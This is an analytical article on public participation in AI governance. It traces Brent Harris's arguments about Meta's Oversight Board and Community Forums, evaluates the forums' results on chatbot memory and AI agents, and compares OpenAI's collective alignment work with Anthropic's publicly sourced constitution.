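# Brent Harris's view of participatory and deliberative governance of AI

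## What does Brent Harris argue, and how far does it reach AI?

Participatory governance of AI lets people outside a company, most of them without technical training, help decide how its AI systems should behave. In the deliberative version, these people learn about a question and discuss it together before giving their views. One strand of the idea comes from social media, where a handful of companies had spent years deciding what billions of people could post before chatbots raised similar problems. While leading governance work at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), the American lawyer Brent Harris argued that such companies should share their hardest decisions with others.

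Harris's known public statements on participatory and deliberative governance date from 2019 to 2022 and concern content moderation (the removal or restriction of users' posts) and virtual worlds. None is about governing AI. The nearest link is a conference biography in the Media Law Resource Center's *Content Moderation and the Oversight Board* (2023), which credits Harris with having "pioneered new ways to govern artificial intelligence and the Metaverse" but gives no examples. When Meta extended its public deliberations to generative AI, other executives made the announcements, Clegg (2023) in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* and Broxmeyer (2024) in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Applying Harris's argument to AI therefore requires inferring from what he said about content moderation and virtual worlds.

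Harris came to technology from regulation and environmental policy. In 2011 he was one of four staff counsels to the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He investigated the management and regulatory failures behind the disaster, according to Concordia's short biography, *Brent Harris* (2022). Facebook hired him between late 2017 and early 2018. In 2019, as director of global affairs and governance, he led the team that designed the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. By August 2022 he was vice president of governance, with a team of 50, and by October 2023 he had become a vice president in augmented reality.

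### Deliberation, and who has the last word

An ordinary poll records what people think about a question they may never have considered. Deliberation adds information and discussion before anyone answers. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery that studies a question, hears from experts and interested parties, and agrees on recommendations. The lottery is usually stratified, which means that organisers draw names within categories such as age or region so that the group resembles the population (*Democratising AI*, 2023). Many people regard the results as more legitimate than the decisions of ordinary legislatures, according to *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deliberate on behalf of absent humans.

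Someone still has to act on a recommendation, however legitimate it is. A company commits in advance to carry out binding decisions, but it may reject advisory recommendations, even where it has promised to answer them publicly. The Oversight Board issues both, as it did in a 2023 case from Cambodia. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. This was a ruling on a piece of content, so Meta had to follow it. The Board also asked Meta to suspend Hun Sen's account, but Meta declined, according to a Washington Post report in the Media Law Resource Center's conference papers.

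### The design of the Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, proposed an outside body to rule on content in November 2018. Harris said on a 2019 Chatham House panel in London, *Who Should Regulate Free Speech Online?*, that at first he had "no idea exactly what this should be". His team spent six months gathering views from more than 650 people from 88 countries in workshops and roundtables, and over 1,200 people sent in submissions.

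The charter followed in September 2019. Users and Facebook can both refer cases. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, Harris (2019) gave two tests for the cases Facebook would send, significance and difficulty. A case was significant if, for example, the content might threaten someone's safety or dignity, reach a great many people, or set off a major public debate. It was difficult if people disputed the decision, existing policy gave no certain answer, or two equally important values conflicted. Panels of about five members draft each decision, and the full Board approves it by majority vote.

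On a press call in January 2020 (Facebook, *Oversight Board for Content Decisions*, 2020), the product manager Fay Johnson promised that the company would carry out rulings on content within seven days. Facebook would also review the Board's policy advice and reply publicly, giving reasons if it declined the advice. When a journalist asked who would hold the company to these commitments, Heather Moore, a member of the governance team, said that the Board would report each year on how quickly Facebook had complied, and could speak out. She named no court or regulator. The rulings were thus "binding" in the sense that Facebook had publicly promised in advance to follow them and would risk its reputation if it did not. Harris said in 2020 that Facebook would implement the rulings unless they broke the law.

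Harris (2020) explained in *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board* that a trust and its company manage Facebook's funding, oversee the Board's operations and hold the members' contracts, so no member works for Facebook. Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide a case. Moore put the first grant at $130 million, which Facebook could not take back and which would cover two three-year terms. She also spoke of a later endowment that would make the Board financially independent. In July 2022, Meta instead approved a further three-year commitment of $150 million, so the Board's income after that still depended on whether Meta chose to renew it.

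The Oversight Board's bylaws of June 2025 still divide its work between decisions about important pieces of content and advisory opinions on Meta's policies (Oversight Board, 2025). The decisions bind even Zuckerberg, as Kate Klonick stressed in her New Yorker account, *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*. But they settle only what happens to particular posts, and Meta continues to write the rules for all the others.

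### The argument of 2022

By 2022 Harris was making a wider case that included ordinary users. He set it out in an op-ed for The Hill, *Governing social media*, in a September interview with the journalist Casey Newton for Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, and in a November post, *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums*, which announced Community Forums, Meta's name for the public deliberations it sponsors. The parts of his argument fit together as a chain of steps, though Harris never laid them out that way.

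Harris's argument starts with the power of private firms. Without new laws, he wrote in the op-ed, they make too many of the decisions about online speech, "leaving too much power in the hands of too few companies". Klonick described Facebook's rules as a body of "laws" for over two billion users in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, her study of how the Board came about. Harris's objection is about legitimacy, or who has the right to decide, so it would stand even if Meta's moderators judged every post correctly.

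Harris asked lawmakers to write what he called long-overdue rules for the internet. But in an interview with Farrar (2019), *Brent Harris on Facebook's Approach to Content Oversight*, he worried that governments "aren't necessarily in the best position to design and understand products". He also said that the Board could not replace local laws, and that the question was how to handle situations the law did not yet cover. So elected governments set the outer limits because they have legitimacy, and some other body decides what to do within them because governments may lack the competence. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute and a fellow panellist at Chatham House, gave elected officials a larger role. He wanted them to make the fundamental decisions about the framework, and preferred oversight of the whole industry to a body that one company sets up for itself.

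Harris then argued that experts should not fill that space alone, though he gave this step the least support. In his account, users deserve a say because the rules govern technologies they use, which is again a point about legitimacy. His earlier experience with the Board suggested a second reason. He told Farrar that the people his team consulted in 2019 had "spotted a lot of issues", and that he expected a stronger institution as a result. This second reason is about better decisions, and a company could accept it without believing that users have any right to decide.

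The last step of Harris's argument, that ordinary people can weigh hard trade-offs if the process is well designed, needs the most evidence. Harris told Platformer that it was "really striking" how many participants in Meta's first trials, on misleading climate content, agreed about the right approach. Agreement among people who started out divided is evidence against the worry that such groups only quarrel, but it does not show that they chose well. In The Hill he also cited constitutional change in Ireland, environmental planning in Uganda and electoral reform in parts of Canada as precedents. The Canadian example is weaker than he made it sound, because assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario proposed new voting systems that then failed in referendums.

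Trust is a third possible ground, but it comes mainly from Newton, who wrote that people struggle to trust a policy when they do not know who made it or why, and that confidence in technology companies was near a record low. Harris wrote little about trust in his own 2022 texts, though his promise to publish the results of the forums with Meta's response would make sense as a way of earning it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek had made a similar argument about the Board in a 2019 article, where she argued that public reasoning can bring people in a divided society to accept rules they disagree with.

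Harris tended not to distinguish between these grounds. Community Forums, he wrote in November, "could improve the quality of governance by giving more people a voice". But the grounds have different implications for how much power the public should get. If the aim is better decisions, advice is enough, provided the company listens to it. If the aim is trust, the company has to let people see what it did with the advice. If the problem is that too few companies hold too much power, advice is not enough, because it doesn't transfer any of that power.

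Harris's wording shifts, sometimes within a sentence, between the public making decisions and the public advising Meta. He told Newton that people could "make some of the hard decisions" about trade-offs "and inform how we proceed". The headline in The Hill, which he may not have written, described readers as helping to make the rules, while the article promised "non-binding recommendations to inform Meta's policies". In the November post, Harris called the forums a new method for making decisions, then specified that participants would make non-binding recommendations and that Meta would respond by explaining any action it took. Whenever he was specific, he described the public as advising and Meta as deciding, so his looser phrases are best read as enthusiasm and not as a commitment.

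He had also been imprecise about the Board. Before the charter existed, he told the Chatham House audience that "Facebook will have to follow what the board recommends", but the charter later made only the Board's rulings on content binding.

Critics have long charged that the Board lets Facebook avoid responsibility for its toughest decisions. Harris has rejected that charge. He gave his fullest reasoning in the 2019 statements, where he said that a private company "shouldn't hold the full responsibility" for decisions affecting two billion people, and that Facebook was also asking for regulation and greater accountability. On this view, the company is sharing a responsibility it should never have held alone. This is a good reply for individual posts, where Facebook gave up the final decision, but a weaker one for policy, where the company kept the final decision and gained a respected body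 to consult. Legal scholars have continued to ask whether the Board is "merely a fig leaf", in the words of *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*. Community Forums are more open to the charge because they have no binding power.

### From posts to AI

Harris came closest to discussing AI in 2019, when Farrar asked whether government regulation could improve Facebook's algorithms, which determine what each user sees. Harris expected more regulation of nearly everything in technology, but he defended the algorithms, saying they help people faced with a vast amount of content. He did not suggest that users or an outside body should have a say in how the algorithms rank content.

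By late 2022, though, Harris had already extended his argument beyond posts. The forum he announced that November, to be held in December, was to deal with conduct in closed virtual spaces, and he wanted its advice on product development as well as policy. The metaverse was also the theme of his November podcast interview, *Brent Harris* (Gaughan, 2022). In The Hill he predicted that companies, developers and everyday users would share responsibility for governing it. The argument extends easily to AI, and others soon made the connection. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran the forums for Meta, responded to his op-ed by naming generative AI as a coming challenge for online platforms. It thought deliberation most useful where a company has no clear internal consensus, where the outcome directly affects users, and where reasonable people can differ over a trade-off. Meta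 has similar criteria for a forum topic, which should be significant, difficult and broad. The first two repeat the 2019 criteria for Board cases, and nothing in them is specific to social media. How a chatbot should handle a contested political question would easily qualify as a forum topic.

The worry about concentrated power also applies to AI, since a few companies decide how the most widely used models respond to everyone. *Democratising AI* argued in 2023 that AI companies can delegate such decisions to representative panels, and will often want to when stakeholders make conflicting demands. It cited Meta's pilots as a precedent.

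Other parts of the argument depend on content moderation. Harris drew his standards from human rights law on free expression, which offers considerable guidance on what a chatbot may say but much less on whether a new model is safe to release. Release safety depends largely on technical facts, on which a panel of users has no special authority. Meta's *Governance Innovation*, a page updated in March 2026, still ties the company's principle of shared decisions to cases that affect people's ability to express themselves. Harris also spoke of asking the people who use Meta's products, but AI can change the working life of someone who has never used a chatbot. *Democratising AI* therefore proposes panels drawn from the whole population of an affected region, or of the world.

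The Oversight Board's binding power is the hardest thing to transfer to AI. The Board can bind Meta on an individual post because the company can restore it or take it down within a week. A ruling that one chatbot answer was wrong would leave the model just as likely to give it again. To change the model's general behaviour, the company would have to alter its training or its standing instructions. Those are questions of policy, on which the Board can only advise Meta.

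## How do Meta's Community Forums work, and what have they changed?

Meta uses its Community Forums for general questions, such as how a chatbot should behave towards everyone who uses it. The forums follow Deliberative Polling, a method developed in the late 1980s by James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, inform them about the topic, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

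Participants rate proposals that the organisers have written and, unlike members of a citizens' assembly, do not have to agree on anything. Meta therefore mostly receives ratings and the main themes of the discussions, although Harris spoke of "recommendations" when he announced the forums.

### From the question to the results

Meta has a large part in choosing the question. For the October 2023 forum on chatbots, its generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that sent an observer. Meta also picked the four countries. Canning Malkin, who studies global citizens' assemblies, told the magazine that government sponsors limit a deliberation before anyone selects the participants. The magazine added that private firms complicate matters further. A 2025 forum on AI glasses shows how such limits can arise. Participants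 rated several options for who should decide how people use the glasses in public: the users themselves, companies, governments, the AI assistant, or nobody. The options did not include an independent board of the kind Harris had built.

Polling firms then recruit the sample. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its opt-in online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, as Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would fill in both surveys without receiving a briefing or joining a discussion. 1,545 people took part, just over 9% of those first surveyed.

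YouGov weighted the answers to match each country's population by age, gender and education, and Stanford described the weighted results as generalisable. That description is too confident, because weighting can correct for having too many graduates, but not for participants' unusual interest in AI or willingness to spend part of a weekend discussing it. About 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Users and non-users held similar views on most proposals, which limits the resulting bias, but American users were 20 to 30 points more supportive than non-users of letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romance.

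The briefing for the 2023 forum ran to about 50 pages and came with videos. Meta develops such materials with Stanford and other outside experts, and an advisory committee vets them. The committee also supplies many of the experts who later answer questions, so its membership matters a good deal. At the 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants could also ask questions of a chatbot that drew only on the briefing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that 56.5% of American participants used it and, in its companion report on India (2026), that 85.2% of Indian participants did.

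Participants talk by video in groups of about ten, with software instead of a human moderator. The software keeps a queue of speakers, prompts quiet members to speak, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the proposals. In 2023 it limited each turn to 45 seconds. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw long silences, because many speakers did not realise they could give up their remaining time, and some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing. The observer still found enough real discussion to expect such platforms to last. Two years later, over 90% of the American participants in the glasses forum agreed that the platform had given everyone a chance to take part, although 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

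Each group ends by drafting questions for a panel of experts, which had six members in 2023. After the panels, participants fill in the second survey. Stanford publishes the results, and Meta's governance staff take them to the company's product and policy teams.

Chang and colleagues used the control group to estimate how the forum itself changed people's opinions. They subtracted the change among controls from the change among participants over the same period. For example, German participants' average support for chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user being told fell by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. But support also fell by 0.50 among German controls, who had no discussions, and the remaining difference of 0.19 could easily be due to chance.

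The comparison has two weaknesses. About 74% of the controls completed the second survey, but only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, so the participants were a more self-selected group and might have changed differently even without the forum. The controls also had no briefing, experts or discussion, so the comparison cannot show which of these changed people's minds.

### The 2022 forums

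Meta began with a pilot on misleading climate content, with 257 participants from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. In December 2022 it held a much larger forum on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, with 6,488 participants from 32 countries by Meta's count. They considered how far platform owners are responsible for protecting people there. The Stanford lab concluded in *Metaverse Community Forum* that deliberation on a global scale was "entirely feasible". The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) likewise judged the early forums workable and their recommendations concrete. Both organisations had helped to run the forums, but the participant numbers alone support the narrower claim that such an event can be held.

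### What participants thought about AI

Participants in the 2023 forum considered 38 proposals and tended to accept a wide range of chatbot behavior as long as users knew about it. Support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed rose from 45.9% to 61.5% in Spain and from 52.7% to 63.4% in Brazil, with smaller rises in Germany (53.3% to 57.9%) and the United States (47.1% to 51.7%). Without that condition, no more than a quarter of participants in any country approved. Participants also became more relaxed about how often a chatbot should identify itself. The share of American participants who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 33.6% to 19%, as many moved towards occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. Most participants stayed cautious about romance. More than 70% in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, although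 the share of German participants who would let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 25.7% to 37.2%.

To test how much of the change in opinion came from the forum, Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, 144 comparisons in all. Thirty showed a statistically significant difference: eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about seven. The forum therefore changed some opinions, but on most proposals any effect was too small to detect. Stanford reasonably points out that an opinion people still hold after hearing counter-arguments is also worth knowing.

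Broxmeyer made the effect sound larger when announcing the results for Meta, saying that perspectives had changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". In Stanford's country tables, that figure is the rise in the share of Germans who correctly answered a knowledge question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up. The largest shift for or against any proposal was about 16 points.

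In October 2024 Meta held a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, in five other countries (India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey). It had 887 participants, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's second *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of 1,033. Participants rated 19 proposals. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that they welcomed agents that ask clarifying questions before producing anything and were less comfortable with agents that finish tasks without showing what they are doing.

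Stanford itself convened the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants came from India and the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology were among the groups that vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to riskier uses if, for instance, the user had to approve the final step. They liked agents that adapt to a user's culture, provided the agent asks about it first. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports these findings without percentages and does not mention a control group, so it is hard to tell how strongly participants held these views or whether the forum helped form them. The lab planned another industry-wide forum, with more companies,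 for 2026.

Meta's own forum on AI glasses and other wearables took place in the same month and produced more detailed results. Among the 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that constantly process the surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for recording only on the user's instruction rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. After the discussions, only 23.9% wanted companies to make the rules for public places, about the same as before, while support for governments making them rose from 31.6% to 38.9%. Most preferred to leave it to individuals. The forum had a control group, but in its American report the lab compares the two groups' opinions only before the event, so it is unclear how much of the later change the forum caused.

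In all ten national samples for which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives figures from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives was higher after the forum than before it. The rise ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States the share went from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023, and from 38.2% to 47.2% among a different sample in 2025. The rise may reflect experience with AI, since many participants started using it around the time of the forums. It may also reflect briefings that made AI look attractive, and Meta, which paid for the events, sells AI products. The published comparison with controls in 2023 covers the proposals but not this general attitude, so it can't show what caused the rise.

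### An example: should a chatbot remember?

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can give more useful answers, but it has to keep personal information to do so. The 2023 forum offered three versions. In the first, the chatbot uses past conversations even if the user does not know. In the second, the user knows. In the third, the user can also see and delete the chat history. Participants received background material and arguments for and against. Chang and colleagues' report does not reprint those arguments, so readers cannot judge from it how balanced the briefing was.

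The percentages in favour, before and after deliberation, were as follows.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| if the user is informed | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |

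Compared with controls, deliberation reduced average support for memory without notice by 1.15 points on the ten-point scale in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States and 0.49 in Spain. Support also fell in Germany, but the change was not statistically significant. Deliberation also increased support for letting people delete their history everywhere except Germany.

The forum had much less effect on support for the middle version, the one Meta has stressed. Broxmeyer wrote that agreement with it "rose as a result of the deliberations". The share in favour rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. In the United States, the average rating rose just as much among controls as among participants, and part of the rise in the American share came from undecided people making up their minds. Participants moved significantly more than controls only in Spain, and nearly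 half of that gap arose because the Spanish controls became less favourable to the idea.

In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta describes an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it, and says the findings informed its strategy on chatbot memory. Most of that consensus existed before participants deliberated. At least two thirds of them in every country already agreed in the first survey, so an ordinary poll would have told Meta much the same. Deliberation strengthened their opposition to secret memory and their wish for control. On the same page, Meta mentions user controls and transparency, and says the results guided features such as notifications. Participants in the 2024 forum, held in five other countries, went further on control. They preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers,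 rather than have memory as a default or be asked about it only once.

### What Meta did with the results

Harris promised that Meta would publish the results of its forum on virtual worlds, along with a response and an explanation of "any actions". Meta has since made a looser commitment, covering all its forums, to post updates on how it is putting the public's input into practice. The table lists what it had reported by June 2026.

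| Forum | Participants | Effect on products that Meta reports |
|---|---|---|
| Climate content, 2022 | 257 | None named |
| Bullying in virtual worlds, December 2022 | 6,488 | A speech-detection tool called mute assist |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 | Approach to memory, notifications, a more neutral default style |
| AI agents, October 2024 | 887 | None named |
| AI agents (industry-wide), November 2025 | 503 | None named |
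| AI wearables, November 2025 | 550 | None named |

Meta has kept its promise to publish results better than the rest of its promise, and has explained much less about how it used them. When the 2023 forum's results came out the following year, Broxmeyer said only that teams had been reviewing them because they could help with future work. The account of memory and neutral defaults in the table comes from a page that Meta updated almost two and a half years after the forum. For the 2024 forum, Meta lists what participants wanted and calls this a "helpful perspective", but names no change to any product. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* does the same. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* adds that the company's product teams "receive briefings" on the work.

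Meta does not break its promise to explain "any actions" if it takes none, but readers then cannot tell whether it rejected a proposal, is still considering it, or adopted it without saying so. The company also does not answer the proposals one by one. Meta argues that the forums deal with long-term questions, so their influence may take time and spread over many decisions. That is a fair defence for the 2025 forums but a weaker one for 2024, because Meta had had 17 months to find an example when it updated that page.

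Participants in 2023 had no prior agreement from Meta on follow-up, and an observer from the magazine Democracy Technologies found that some were unsure why the company was consulting them at all. Kris Rose, then Meta's head of governance insights, told the magazine that it was "a fair question" how the public could know that the company would use the results, but insisted that the commitment was "very real".

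Even where Meta names a change, its statements alone cannot establish that the forum caused it. In the most specific case, Meta credits the 2022 forum with a "direct role" in adding mute assist to the tools it offers creators of virtual worlds. But Meta has not published what it planned before the forum met, so the outcome can't be compared with its earlier plans. Meta also had its own commercial reasons to want chatbots that remember their users. It is unclear, too, whether the forum led to the neutral default. The closest proposal in the 2023 survey, that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, had majority support in all four countries from the start, and the forum did not change opinion on it significantly in any of them. Meta's designers could have chosen that default because of ordinary user research or out of caution. Meta also consults academics and other experts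 on the same issues, and it chooses which effects to report.

Better evidence would be a decision that Meta recorded before a forum and reversed afterwards, with internal documents showing why. Failing that, Meta could publish its intended policy before participants meet and then report what it kept and changed for each proposal.

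## How do efforts at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project compare?

Like Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the public about AI behaviour in 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paid outside teams to invent ways of doing this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted for. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit led by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, worked with both companies. These efforts differ in who sets the agenda, who takes part, how the organisers combine people's views, where the result enters the product, and what the company owes the public in return.

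### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI argued, much as Harris does, that no single company should dictate such decisions, but said the experiments were not intended to be binding "at least for now".

OpenAI gave teams a list of questions, such as whether assistants should give medical advice or offer emotional support, and let them add their own. It limited the grants to how models behave, partly because it could then test a recommended behaviour against the existing one. This excluded subjects such as the distribution of AI's benefits. Each team had to involve at least 500 people, publish a report and release its code. OpenAI wrote that better methods mattered more than the specific answers.

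Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries competed for the grants, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners. Two of the teams handled disagreement very differently. Collective Dialogues looked for guidelines that opposing groups would all support. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), every guideline it produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, even on vaccine information. But a small group in each session thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overrode them.

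Generative Social Choice instead produced a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion proportionally. If the list has five statements, a group that shares a view and makes up a fifth of the participants should find that view in one of them. This is fairer to minorities but harder to turn into a product. A company can adopt a widely supported guideline as it stands, but its staff would have to choose between the conflicting positions on a list, unless the product offers several settings.

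Some of the teams' findings also matter for Meta's forums. Several teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. The results of a single weekend forum may therefore be a poor guide to what the public wants two years later.

OpenAI said in January 2024 that it would form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into its models. The team would also pilot the grant winners' prototypes.

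### OpenAI's collective alignment work

The team's work came to centre on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A fuller attempt followed that August.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had chosen these prompts because the ideal response was open to dispute. Participants did not discuss anything with one another or read the Model Spec.

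Researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, and some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules. OpenAI acknowledges this influence and says a different model might interpret the same rules differently.

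OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the drafts against what participants had written. The researcher noticed points the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

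OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. One adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, provided it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, gives the old and new wording, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account. Both also describe two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it, saying that safeguards needed more research and product work.

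The refusal on political targeting is defensible. Participants judged single conversations, where a tailored message may look harmless, and were never asked to consider what millions of such messages could do to an election. In a deliberative process, they could have heard that argument and answered again. Instead, OpenAI made the argument itself after their participation had ended.

OpenAI adopted the change that clarified its existing policy and refused the one that would have altered it. It expected something like this, since it says public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. OpenAI still gives the public more than Meta does in one respect, because it published the participants' responses as a dataset and explained why it turned down particular proposals, so outsiders can dispute its reasons.

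OpenAI keeps final authority over its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one recurring source of updates, alongside problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic already had a method, Constitutional AI, for training a model from a written set of principles called a model constitution. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of the constitution. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and developers use those choices to train it further. Changing the principles should therefore change the model's behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked what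 would happen if the public supplied the principles. Huang and Siddarth, for CIP, led the work with Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, and CIP ran the public input stage.

The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had produced unusable data in pilots. Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform for large-scale opinion gathering, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers started with 21 example statements, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

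This gave participants more influence over the agenda than participants in Meta's or OpenAI's efforts, who mostly rated what the organisers presented. But participants in this exercise had no briefing or experts and did not talk to each other, so it was participatory but not deliberative in the terms used here. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion between participants in future work.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a constitution could not implement, which left 275 statements. One participant's statement, "The AI should report illegal activity", raised a real question about what the product should do, but they removed it because a written principle cannot give a model the means to report anyone.

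The team then had to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorted voters into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of one group would agree with it, multiplied by the corresponding probability for the other group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The larger group had nearly twice as many members as the smaller, so a statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller would have the support of about three quarters of all voters but score only 0.38.

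The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as pointing towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule partly addresses that concern, because either of the two groups could keep a statement out, but it doesn't protect a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group. The rule also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes, so it provides the least public guidance on contested questions, where a company most needs it.

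Anthropic's standard constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they too had 95, which put the cut-off score at about 0.72. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

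### How the publicly guided model performed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The two models were almost equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, against 72.4% for the standard model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 85.6% against 85.2%.

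The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. It also showed less bias in six of the nine than Claude Instant 1.2, a model Anthropic had already released.

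Human raters found little difference between the two models. On a chess-style rating scale, the public model scored 6 for helpfulness and the standard model 8, a gap well within the margin of error. On safety, the standard model scored 22 and the public model 0, a barely significant gap equivalent to the standard model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmfulness" in their results table but discuss it as harmlessness, so it is unclear which model the raters thought safer.

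On political questions, though, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion than the standard model's, across the whole spectrum from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give a view on politics. The public had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model will resemble the public less in an opinion survey. The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

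These results show that a company can train a model on public principles with no obvious loss in capability. They are weaker evidence that public authorship itself improved the model. If Anthropic's staff had written the same sentences about impartiality and disability, the training would have had the same effect. The study also did not measure whether the public model followed the principles people had voted for. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing model constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a trained model follows each specific principle. The study's researchers also left it to the model, rather than the participants, to decide which principle should take priority when two conflict.

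### What Anthropic uses now

Public input has reached a commercial Claude model at least once. Anthropic said in the technical documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from the collective experiment. Anthropic wrote or selected the other principles itself.

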